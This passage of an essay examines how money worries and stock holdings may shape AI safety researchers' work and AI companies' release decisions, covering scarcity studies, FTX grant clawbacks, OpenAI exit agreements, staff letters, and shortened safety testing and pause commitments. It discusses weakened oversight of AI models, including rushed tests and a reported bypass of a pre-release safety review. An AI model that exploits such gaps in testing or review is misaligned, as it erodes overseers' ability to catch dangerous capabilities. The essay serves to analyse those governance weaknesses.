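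Some other evidence for scarcity theory has replicated poorly. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, chose 20 scarcity studies that could be run online and repeated each with two and a half times as many participants. Only four of the repeated studies gave a statistically significant result. Most of those four asked people to imagine or recall being short of money and then make a financial decision, and the team found little sign that such prompts affect thinking in general.

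In 2022, O'Donnell and colleagues published a correction that fixed some errors in their analysis and withdrew one replication, which they ran again. They also acknowledged that two of the original studies had not found a significant effect. The researchers behind scarcity theory objected to the whole replication effort in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). The online replications could not test what happens to people in real financial trouble, such as the farmers.

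Prompting people to think about money worries has had inconsistent effects in offline experiments too. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* reports an experiment in rural China in which thinking about urgent expenses lowered scores on a reasoning test by 8.4 percentage points in Yunnan but made no difference in Shaanxi.

*The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier meta-analysis, *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* by de Almeida, Scott and colleagues, estimated the gap in performance associated with scarcity at 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations. But much of the evidence behind that estimate is correlational, and people with less money often differ in other ways, such as education. Combining many studies gives a clearer result but doesn't necessarily correct for those differences.

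The evidence that money worries harm work is strongest for people in serious financial trouble, and it comes from studies in which people actually gained or lost money. Routine shortages probably matter much less. Running low on cash a few days before payday is unlikely to make a researcher misread a test result, but the risk of losing her home or having to repay a year's income might.

### Rich on paper and short of cash

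Employees of AI companies are well paid, so few of them are likely to have serious trouble paying ordinary bills. But they may owe tax on their stock before they can sell it.

Suppose an employee of a private company has 10,000 options with a purchase price of $2.91, the average at Anthropic before its IPO, and the shares are now valued at $50. Buying the shares costs her $29,100. In the United States, she may also owe tax on the $470,900 gain, even if she keeps the shares. For many startup options this is the alternative minimum tax, which would come to roughly $130,000 at its top rate of 28%. She would then need about $160,000 in cash for shares that she can't sell until the company organises a tender offer or goes public.

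If the share price then collapses, she still owes tax based on the price on the day she used the options. After the crash of 2000, some technology workers owed tax on gains that no longer existed. An employee in that position would resemble the inventors who owed more than their homes were worth, except that her job and her debt would both be tied to the same company.

Most employees can avoid this by waiting to exercise their options until they can immediately sell some of the shares. The choice is harder for people who leave, since many companies give them only about three months to exercise their options or lose them. Private companies also commonly set up restricted stock units so that no tax is due until a sale or an IPO.

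An IPO can make all that tax due at once, but it also lets employees sell stock to pay it. An American employer usually withholds federal income tax at 22% on the first $1 million of stock pay in a year and 37% on anything above that. Because 37% is also the top tax rate, the employee's remaining federal bill on the stock is at most about $150,000. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in stock could have easily covered that by selling $1 million of it on the first day of trading.

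Financial strain is probably uncommon among long-serving staff at Anthropic now, and large tender offers have probably reduced it at OpenAI. It is more likely at smaller private companies, or among people who borrowed heavily because they expected to be rich. Someone who took out a large mortgage based on the value of her stock could get into financial difficulty if the share price fell, even if she still had far more wealth than most people.

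Financial strain could also strengthen the incentive to release a model early. The Americans who were waiting for payday wanted money sooner because they needed cash. An employee with a tax bill due in April may care a great deal whether a share sale happens in March or June, and delaying a model could delay the sale.

### Living from grant to grant

Many independent safety researchers work alone or at small non-profit organisations and live on charitable grants, which often last a year or less. They seldom have stock to fall back on, and the field has relied on a small number of donors.

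The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, showed how quickly funding for AI safety work could disappear. In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which supported work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks, and committed roughly $160 million within months. All of the fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some researchers had already left jobs or hired people because of those promises.

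Researchers who had already received their grants also worried that they might have to repay the money, even if they had spent it on rent and food. US bankruptcy law allows administrators to try to recover some payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy, and a person who received a gift generally has a weaker defence than one who sold something at a fair price.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, said it would return a $1.25 million grant from FTX. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that ran several projects on global risks, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate eventually recovered enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts on the day of the filing, but grant recipients could not have known that in 2022.

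This was a more serious shock than waiting for payday. These people had lost income, might have owed a debt of unknown size, and didn't know when the uncertainty would end. If strain harms research anywhere in AI safety, the effect should have been visible among them in late 2022 and 2023. But a drop in their output would be hard to interpret, because they also had to spend time looking for new funding, and some had to stop their research.

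More money was available by 2025. That February, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest charitable funder, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. This money helped the field as a whole, but researchers on one-year grants still had to find their next grant.

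In 2026, the Anthropic IPO created a much larger potential source of money. If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their stock, they will donate about $112 billion. One per cent of that would be more than $1 billion. It is unclear how much will go to independent safety research, or when, and researchers can't use the money for living expenses until it arrives.

That money would also tie researchers' incomes to the share price of a company whose models some of them evaluate, so even researchers who receive no stock from the company may have a reason to hope it does well. Anthropic's stock fell by nearly a third in its first few days of trading. Anthropic is less risky than FTX was, because it has a real business and FTX's failure involved fraud, but a field that depends on one fortune is vulnerable whatever the fortune's source.

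Short grants can harm research even if nobody is distracted by worry. A researcher who spends six weeks of a one-year grant applying for the next loses more than a tenth of her working time. She may also sensibly choose a project that will produce a paper in nine months over one that needs 18 to give a clear answer. A longer grant would solve that problem, but a larger one of the same length might not. Paying a grant in advance instead of in arrears would help more with immediate bills, as the early payments did in Odisha.

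No published study appears to have measured both financial strain and errors among people who do AI safety work. A funder could do this fairly cheaply by paying a randomly chosen half of its grant recipients several months early, then giving everyone the same model transcripts with known signs of danger hidden in them. If those paid early found more of the signs, and the difference was greatest among people with debts or few savings, financial strain would be the likely cause.

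The inventors who suffered least in 2008 were those who could most easily find another job. Many independent safety researchers have the same protection, because AI companies want people with their skills. But a job at an AI company that would end a researcher's money worries usually comes with stock, which would give her a financial stake in the systems she used to check from outside.

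## How company stock affects who joins, speaks up or leaves

An independent researcher may join an AI company for the salary, the work or the stock. Once she has the stock, it can also affect whether she objects to a bad decision or resigns over it.

An employee with unvested or unsold stock can lose money by dissenting. She normally forfeits her unvested stock if she resigns or the company fires her. She keeps her vested stock, but if she can't sell it yet, her criticism could reduce its value. If she holds $10 million in such shares and publishes a warning that lowers the price by 1%, she loses $100,000, whether or not she still works there. A whistleblower law might save her job, but it would not prevent the fall in the share price.

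Selling stock makes leaving easier. Suppose two engineers each have $4 million in unvested stock and think their company is about to make a dangerous mistake. One has $200,000 in savings, so quitting would leave her with that instead of $4.2 million. The other has already sold $10 million of stock, so quitting would leave her with that instead of $14 million. With log utility, the loss matters about nine times as much to the engineer who has sold nothing.

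The same pay package can therefore keep an employee quiet for years and later make it easier for her to speak up. Which effect is stronger depends on how much stock she has sold and on whether the company keeps giving her more.

A rich safety researcher can afford to resign, but if she does, her company loses someone who might have objected to a bad release and stopped it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and those who stay are less likely to complain.

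### Google's self-driving car project

Google once paid the early staff of its self-driving car project so much that some no longer needed the job. *One reason staffers quit Google's car project?*, a 2017 article by the Bloomberg reporters Barr and Bergen, described the pay scheme, which began in 2010 and tied rewards to the project's value instead of Google's advertising profits. According to the full report in The Independent, Google set aside bonuses and equity in the project for several years, then multiplied them by a figure based on periodic valuations. In late 2015, one team member received 16 times the awards built up over four years. At that rate, $500,000 would have become $8 million.

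More staff left in 2016. Two people familiar with the payouts called them "F-you money". But some who left were frustrated with the pace of progress or had doubts about the project's new leader, and others wanted to start their own companies. The money probably made it easier for people to act on reasons they already had. Wealth could do the same for an AI researcher worried about safety.

However, none of the reported reasons for leaving concerned safety, and several people went on to build the same technology elsewhere. Some founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought, and another started Argo AI, which received a $1 billion investment from Ford. Google's car unit, by then called Waymo, alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had recruited its staff for Otto while collecting more than $120 million in incentive payments, as IoT World Today (2017) reported. An arbitration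 panel later ruled for Google. An AI researcher with enough money to resign in protest can also use it to start a rival company, which would add to the race.

The scheme also paid out long before anyone knew whether the cars would succeed. Payments grew as the project reached milestones, although a commercial service was still years away. In December 2016 the company replaced the scheme with a more uniform pay structure.

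### The OpenAI staff letter of 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. OpenAI announced his return on 21 November.

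OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

The prospect of that sale can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size over the previous year, so nearly 400 employees were recent hires who probably had little vested equity to sell. At most about 70 people did not sign, so more than 300 of the recent hires did. They still had a financial reason to sign, since their unvested equity would have been worth very little if the company had collapsed.

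Loyalty and social pressure probably mattered too. Altman had led the company through its greatest success, and once most people had signed, refusing would have been awkward. Threatening to leave was also less risky than it looked, because Microsoft publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who moved. It was unclear, though, how Microsoft would have valued their OpenAI equity.

Some signers may have been thinking mainly of the mission. In the letter, they complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. An employee who believed that OpenAI was more careful than its rivals could sincerely think that its collapse would make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had supported the dismissal but then said he regretted his part in it and signed the letter.

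The letter is poor evidence of which motive mattered most, because money, loyalty and mission all gave people a reason to sign. Nor were employees choosing between their stock and a particular safety measure, since the board had not accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model. The order in which people signed might be better evidence. If money was the main motive, those with the most equity to sell should have signed early, even if they hardly knew Altman.

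### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or signed it and then broke it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a report by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

OpenAI then paid its staff in units, claims on its future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Hasnain quotes a separation letter under which people with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two of the cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, so an employee had only that long to find a lawyer and make a decision that could affect most of her wealth.

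Altman wrote that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the threat. But Business Insider reports that he had signed incorporation documents, dated April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. These gave the company near-arbitrary power to take back former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. He acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, but said his team had noticed it only about a month before. Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that Altman did know. He had the chance to read the documents he signed, but his signature doesn't prove that he read every clause.

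OpenAI's power to block sales of equity was as important as its power to cancel equity. A former employee could usually sell only in a tender offer, so OpenAI could make her equity worthless to her for years by leaving her out of those offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it. His willingness to lose that much is good evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere person can still be wrong about how dangerous a company is.

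After the Vox reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. It said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, so Kokotajlo did not lose his. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the reversal, 13 current and former AI company employees published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The timing suggests that the threat had kept some people quiet, although the press coverage may also have encouraged them.

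Agreements like these also make silence harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a departing researcher has seen something seriously wrong. If people who have seen a problem speak up 80% of the time, her silence lowers that chance to 17%. If an exit agreement means they speak up only 10% of the time, her silence lowers it only to 47%. Outsiders then learn almost nothing from the silence of most former employees.

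### The July 2026 staff statement

Two years later, more than 1,000 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public warning that AI might advance too fast to control. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and oversight that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

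The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on 28 July, when 1,134 people were on it, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Nobody has published a count of how many signers still held stock. At Anthropic, nearly all of them probably did, because all but about 200 employees had at least $1 million in stock at the IPO. Assuming the company's 533 signers still worked there in November, more than 300 of them would have held at least $1 million each, even if all 200 employees with less had signed.

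A large private stake evidently doesn't stop people from supporting a statement like this. But signing it carried very little risk, since an employee is unlikely to lose her job for signing the same statement as her chief executive. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, also notes that senior executives from competing companies signed.

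The request also carries fairly little financial risk for stockholders. It asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible, without asking any company to slow down now. If every company later slowed down together, none would lose customers to a faster rival, so their shares would probably fall less than if one company stopped alone. A shared limit might even protect today's leading companies from new competitors. The signers may have been sincere, but this low risk makes their signatures much weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal.

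Nearly a quarter of the people on the copied list (267) were anonymous. Some may have feared trouble at work even though their executives' names were at the top, while others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees on the list, resigned six weeks later. Huamani (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and did not think they or their competitors were developing AI responsibly.

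He left Anthropic after four months, and its employees have to stay for six before any stock vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* on his departure. The size of his grant is not public. If it vested evenly over four years, as is common, he would have received an eighth of it by staying two more months, at about the time of the IPO. For a $4 million grant, for example, that would be $500,000.

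However, Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, which may have made his Anthropic stock easier to give up, as having already sold $10 million of stock would for the engineer. It also gave him a stake in a rival that might benefit from bad publicity for Anthropic. But he criticised both companies, and the slowdown he wants would restrict both. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon would let companies use no more than 5% of AI computing power for training.

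He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation shows how seriously he took that danger, but is not evidence that money or competition had already damaged the company's safety work.

Some people with similar fears stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Other researchers have resigned over safety after years in the industry, when most of their stock had presumably vested. Public resignations are a poor measure of how many employees are worried, because they don't count those who can't afford to leave or who think they can do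 more good by staying.

Coxon believes AI companies talk about slowing down only to "appease their employees so they don't have mass exodus". If he is right, the risk of losing staff already affects what the companies say, though perhaps not what they do.

Many more Anthropic employees will be able to sell their stock as the lock-up ends in 2027. If unsold stock has been keeping worried safety researchers quiet, more of them should resign or speak out soon after they can sell. A similar rise in departures among sales staff would suggest that people were simply retiring or looking for something new.

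### Who the money attracts

Stock also affects who applies to an AI company. Even if high pay doesn't put off people who care about safety, it can make them a smaller share of the staff. Suppose 100 applicants care mainly about safety and 100 mainly about money, and the company can't tell them apart. About half of its recruits will care mainly about safety. If a soaring share price attracts another 200 applicants who care mainly about money, that share falls to about a quarter.

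Evidence from other jobs is mixed on whether higher pay deters people who want to help others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found that higher advertised salaries for Mexican government jobs attracted applicants who were more able and no less interested in public service. In Uganda, Deserranno (2019) found in *Financial Incentives as Signals* that advertising higher earnings for community health workers attracted more applicants but discouraged those who cared most about others. The sums were tiny compared with AI companies' stock grants, so neither result is a reliable guide to the effect of a chance at $10 million.

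A reputation for caution can attract different people. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), Amodei wrote in a November 2026 blog post that many recruits had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. But he has also reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

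Anthropic requires every candidate to take a culture interview, which it uses to try to find out how they would weigh safety against the company's financial interests. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the interviews, one applicant recalled being asked about a safety decision that would send the stock to zero, while others remembered a more general question about safety measures that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script the interviews, which could explain the difference.

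Accounts also differ on when the stock question began. Two former employees said it was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", but that claim does not cover the stock question specifically. All three accounts could be true if Anthropic added the question to an existing interview in 2025 or shortly before.

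Such a question can select for motive only if people with different motives answer it differently. Suppose 60% of candidates care mainly about the mission, and 90% of them give the answer the company wants. If only 30% of the other candidates give that answer, 82% of those who pass will care mainly about the mission. If 80% of the others have learned to give it, the figure is 63%, barely above the 60% among all candidates.

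The second case is probably closer to the truth now. The question is public, and Fore reports that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching. A candidate who wants the stock has an incentive to say that losing it would be fine.

Asking candidates how they would feel if their stock fell to zero may even count against honest people. A candidate who admitted that this would be unwelcome wrote on Blind that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including many who would still report a dangerous test result. Their answers therefore reveal little about how they would act, which is what matters.

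Anthropic also asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. This could be more useful than the stock question, because an interviewer can ask for details of what the person did and what they lost by doing it. Someone who once lost a promotion for reporting a fault has given stronger evidence than someone who predicts how they would behave, since a prediction requires no sacrifice. The stock question might still help in a different way, because employees who joined after hearing it would have less reason to feel cheated if the company gave up its AI plans.

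Even a perfect test of motive would not guarantee good safety work, because someone devoted to the mission may be too ready to believe that the company is fulfilling it. Someone who joined for the money may still be a meticulous tester.

### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

Hiring decent people might not be enough to make a company act responsibly. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, starts from the premise that going bankrupt and destroying the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. On financial grounds alone, it should risk destroying the world, even if every employee would prefer to lose the market share.

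Selective hiring is one way a company could end up making that choice. Imagine ten equally skilled people who estimate the risk at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24%. Their average, 10%, is correct. If the company hires only those who think the risk is below 5%, its three employees' estimates average 2.3%. Nobody has given in to greed, and all three sincerely believe that the plan is safe enough.

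People worried about AI may refuse to apply, so hiring can be selective even if the company doesn't deliberately reject them. An OpenAI employee who replied to the post, apparently the researcher Leo Gao, called selective hiring "very real". He wrote that many people who fear AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often leave because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of its staff did not take the risk seriously.

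He was more sceptical about some of the post's other suggestions. The post suggested that a company could keep teams apart so that no one sees the whole danger, but he doubted that this made much difference at OpenAI. It also suggested that a company could fire people who object. He knew of only one colleague whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and said that the circumstances were complicated. More often, people felt sidelined and left. He also thought that many senior staff no longer cared about getting richer, and that very able people who did would usually leave after a few years to retire or start a company. These are one insider's guesses, but they fit what happened at Google's car project.

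A more charitable explanation is that employees may stay and accept a risky decision because they believe their own company will use its power better than whichever rival would replace it. That can be a sound argument for people at the most careful company, but staff at several competing companies seem to believe it about their own employer, and they can't all be right.

Even employees who agree that a decision is wrong may find it hard to act together. Suppose that a company can't release a model if 30 of its 100 engineers refuse to work on it, and that each one who refuses will lose $2 million in unvested stock. Each engineer would give up $20 million to stop the release. Refusing still makes sense for her only if there is more than a 10% chance that her refusal will decide the outcome. If she expects only five colleagues to join her, she will probably carry on working, and so will everyone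 who reasons the same way. Doubling the unvested stock would raise the necessary chance to 20%.

Employees sometimes overcome this problem. OpenAI's staff did so within days in 2023, but their financial interests gave them a reason to join in. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it was so small compared with the company's revenue that giving it up cost stockholders almost nothing. There is no known case of employees forcing an AI company to hold back a major model at a large cost to their own stock.

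## Decisions to release models at companies whose leaders hold large stakes

Employees have little power over a release unless many of them act together, so the decision is usually made by a company's leaders, who also tend to own the most stock. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to describe his stake under oath. He was a defendant in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. Musk alleged that Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had broken a promise to keep it a non-profit and had enriched themselves. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a rival to his own AI company, xAI.

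### Greg Brockman's journal

Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not personally invested any money in the company, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of it.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about his private journal from 2017, when the founders were arguing over how to raise money and who should be in control. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an entry from that September in which Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and later, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reports that one plan, which the founders never adopted, would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares and Brockman 11%.

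Brockman said he had been choosing between accepting Musk's terms and building a company without him. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* quotes him on his thinking at the time: "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good." With that much, he would not have minded which option they took. He also told the court that money was secondary to his work and that he had not taken part in the board's vote on his pay, according to the Daily Tribune (2026).

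Molo asked why, if $1 billion was enough, Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's non-profit. Brockman answered that the non-profit was already the best-funded in history, with a roughly $200 billion stake in the company. After Molo repeated the question several times, the judge said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question".

This exchange is relevant to whether another billion dollars matters to someone who is already very rich. If Brockman meant what he said, most of his stake should have little influence on his decisions. But then he could also have given most of it away without losing much that mattered to him, and he had not done so. He may have had other reasons to keep the stock, such as its voting power or a plan to donate it later.

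The court never decided what had motivated OpenAI's leaders. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk said that he would appeal and that nobody had ruled on the merits. He was right that nobody had, so the verdict is not evidence for or against his view of the defendants.

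### What a motive from 2017 can show

Even if the court had found that Brockman badly wanted to be rich, that would not show that money affected any safety decision. In 2017 OpenAI had no commercial product, and the journal entry concerns Musk and the company's legal form. The important release decisions came years later, involved many other people and depended on test results that did not yet exist.

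Many founders want to be rich, including those who make careful decisions. Suppose 95% of founders whose stake later distorts their judgement once hoped for a fortune, as did 80% of other founders. If there was a 30% chance that a particular founder's judgement was distorted, learning that he had hoped for a fortune would raise that chance only to 34%.

Stronger evidence would be a message in which someone argued for a launch date because of an upcoming share sale, or a series of similar launches in which OpenAI tested less when its leaders had more to gain. No such message seems to have emerged at the trial.

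Private wealth is also only one possible reason for a company to hurry or delay a release. The company may need revenue to pay for staff and computing, or it may fear losing to a competitor. Its leaders may also sincerely disagree with their critics about the risk, in which case well-informed people who own no stock should disagree about it too. A launch close to a rival's may suggest competition, while one close to a share sale may suggest private wealth.

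### The safety board and the lawyers

The trial did produce testimony about one safety decision. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need this review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

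According to a Reuters report quoted by Lenz, Murati compared Altman's statement with what "Jason" (evidently Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer) told her and found that the two did not match. Her testimony therefore rests on checking a specific claim with the person who should have known, and not only on an impression of Altman's character.

Other witnesses described similar problems. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a former director, spoke of his "resistance of board oversight". Altman denied being dishonest. Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she has an interest in the matter, but she testified under oath.

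Even if Murati's testimony is accurate, it doesn't show why Altman would have wanted to avoid the review. Private wealth is the least likely of four possible explanations, since he held no direct equity in OpenAI. He may have wanted a quick release to bring in revenue or to keep the company ahead of a rival, or he may have sincerely thought the model was too similar to an earlier one to need a full review. That belief would explain why he wanted to skip the review, but not why he would give a false account of the lawyers' advice. He could have misunderstood the lawyers, but Murati did not believe he had.

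### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model in only about a week before launching it that May. Some employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

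Competition explains the timing well. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch before the conference. OpenAI also needed money because it was spending billions of dollars a year more than it earned.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported complaints from outside groups that they had only days to test new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing, which suggests that short tests may miss such abilities. Testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes gave them an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed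 and thoroughness.

That defence could be sincere and partly correct. Automated tests can try thousands of prompts in a night, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month did in 2023. But automation helps most with dangers testers already know how to look for. Running existing tests faster does not replace the two months people might need to work out what else to test.

The dates of staff share sales offer a rough check on whether private wealth played a role in the hurried launches. Two large OpenAI sales took place in late 2024 and October 2025, each about six months after one of those launches. If executives had been rushing to meet a sale date, we would expect a much shorter gap, though a successful launch could still have raised the price in the next sale. This check covers only two launches, and OpenAI held other sales.

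Google's behaviour also suggests that competition was a motive. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published a safety report on it several weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental. Most of its parent company's revenue came from advertising, so a few weeks' head start for one model would have made little difference to the value of most employees' stock.

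At the trial, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the economic rewards of being first to build human-level AI "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration". Asked whether the same incentives would affect Musk, he agreed they would if Tesla was also trying to build such AI, Local News Matters reports. Russell was describing how companies are likely to behave and did not say that a stake had affected any particular test.

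OpenAI was more cautious with a free product. In July 2025 it postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, and Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. It was the second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. The decision makes sense on safety grounds, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But it also cost OpenAI less than delaying a paid product would have, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a lot of revenue at stake.

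### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the policy's reason: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

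This argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster and two careless rivals add one point each. If the careful developer stops and the rivals don't change, the total falls from 2.5% to 2%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it leads the rivals to add more than 1.25 points each, an increase of over 25%. That might happen if they took over the careful company's best engineers and customers, or if governments stopped hearing its advice. But a pause by a leading company might also alarm rivals enough to slow them down.

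People with no stock in Anthropic could accept this argument, since in models of AI races, too, stopping alone may achieve little. Anthropic has also fairly consistently preferred a joint pause to a solitary one. In June 2026, according to Axios, it published a warning about self-improving AI systems and called for a global pause in development.

But the argument is also very convenient for the company. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and a developer can nearly always point to a less careful rival. If that is reason enough to continue, it applies however alarming the test results are. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes a similar argument from OpenAI, that a company which holds back alone can fall behind, and presents common rules as the remedy.

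Anthropic attributed the change to competition. The need for revenue is another plausible reason, because a company that stops training eventually has nothing new to sell. The role of private wealth is harder to assess. Staff were able to sell shares in early 2026, around the time of the change, and a pause could have lowered the price. But they sold less than investors were ready to buy, which suggests that few were desperate to cash out. Anthropic's leaders kept most of their stock, which gave them a much stronger reason to care about the price than that one sale did.

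### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after weakening its promise, Anthropic withheld a finished model from general release. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It launched a version for general use in June, with added safeguards. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios.

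Mythos posed a real danger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear how much it helped people to find them. Criminals could have used a general release to attack hospitals or banks that had not yet repaired their systems.

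Restricting the model meant giving up about two months of sales to the general public, a real cost for a company with investors to satisfy and large computing bills. A rival could also have used the time to catch up. Anthropic's leaders waited anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the view that stockholders always prefer an early release.

Anthropic may have delayed the release because doing so was also good for the company. If criminals had used the model in a major attack within days of its launch, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and government action while it was preparing to go public. Even a stockholder who cared only about money would have wanted to avoid that.

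The restriction also brought publicity. A company that announces its model is too good at hacking for general release is giving a warning, but it is also telling customers and investors that it is ahead. Early access to a valuable tool may have turned some of the selected organisations into long-term customers. The delay did not appear to deter investors. The company's valuation more than doubled between the start of the year and its last private round, although much of that rise probably had nothing to do with Mythos.

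The decision may still have been sincere, since a company can profit from doing the right thing. But safety, reputation and private wealth all favoured some restriction, so this case doesn't show which of them Anthropic's leaders would have chosen if they had conflicted. A better test would be a decision about a danger that harmed only outsiders and that nobody could trace to the company.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

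OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are harder to classify, because the company moved between caution and speed within a few weeks. The order of events matters, especially for the planned IPO.

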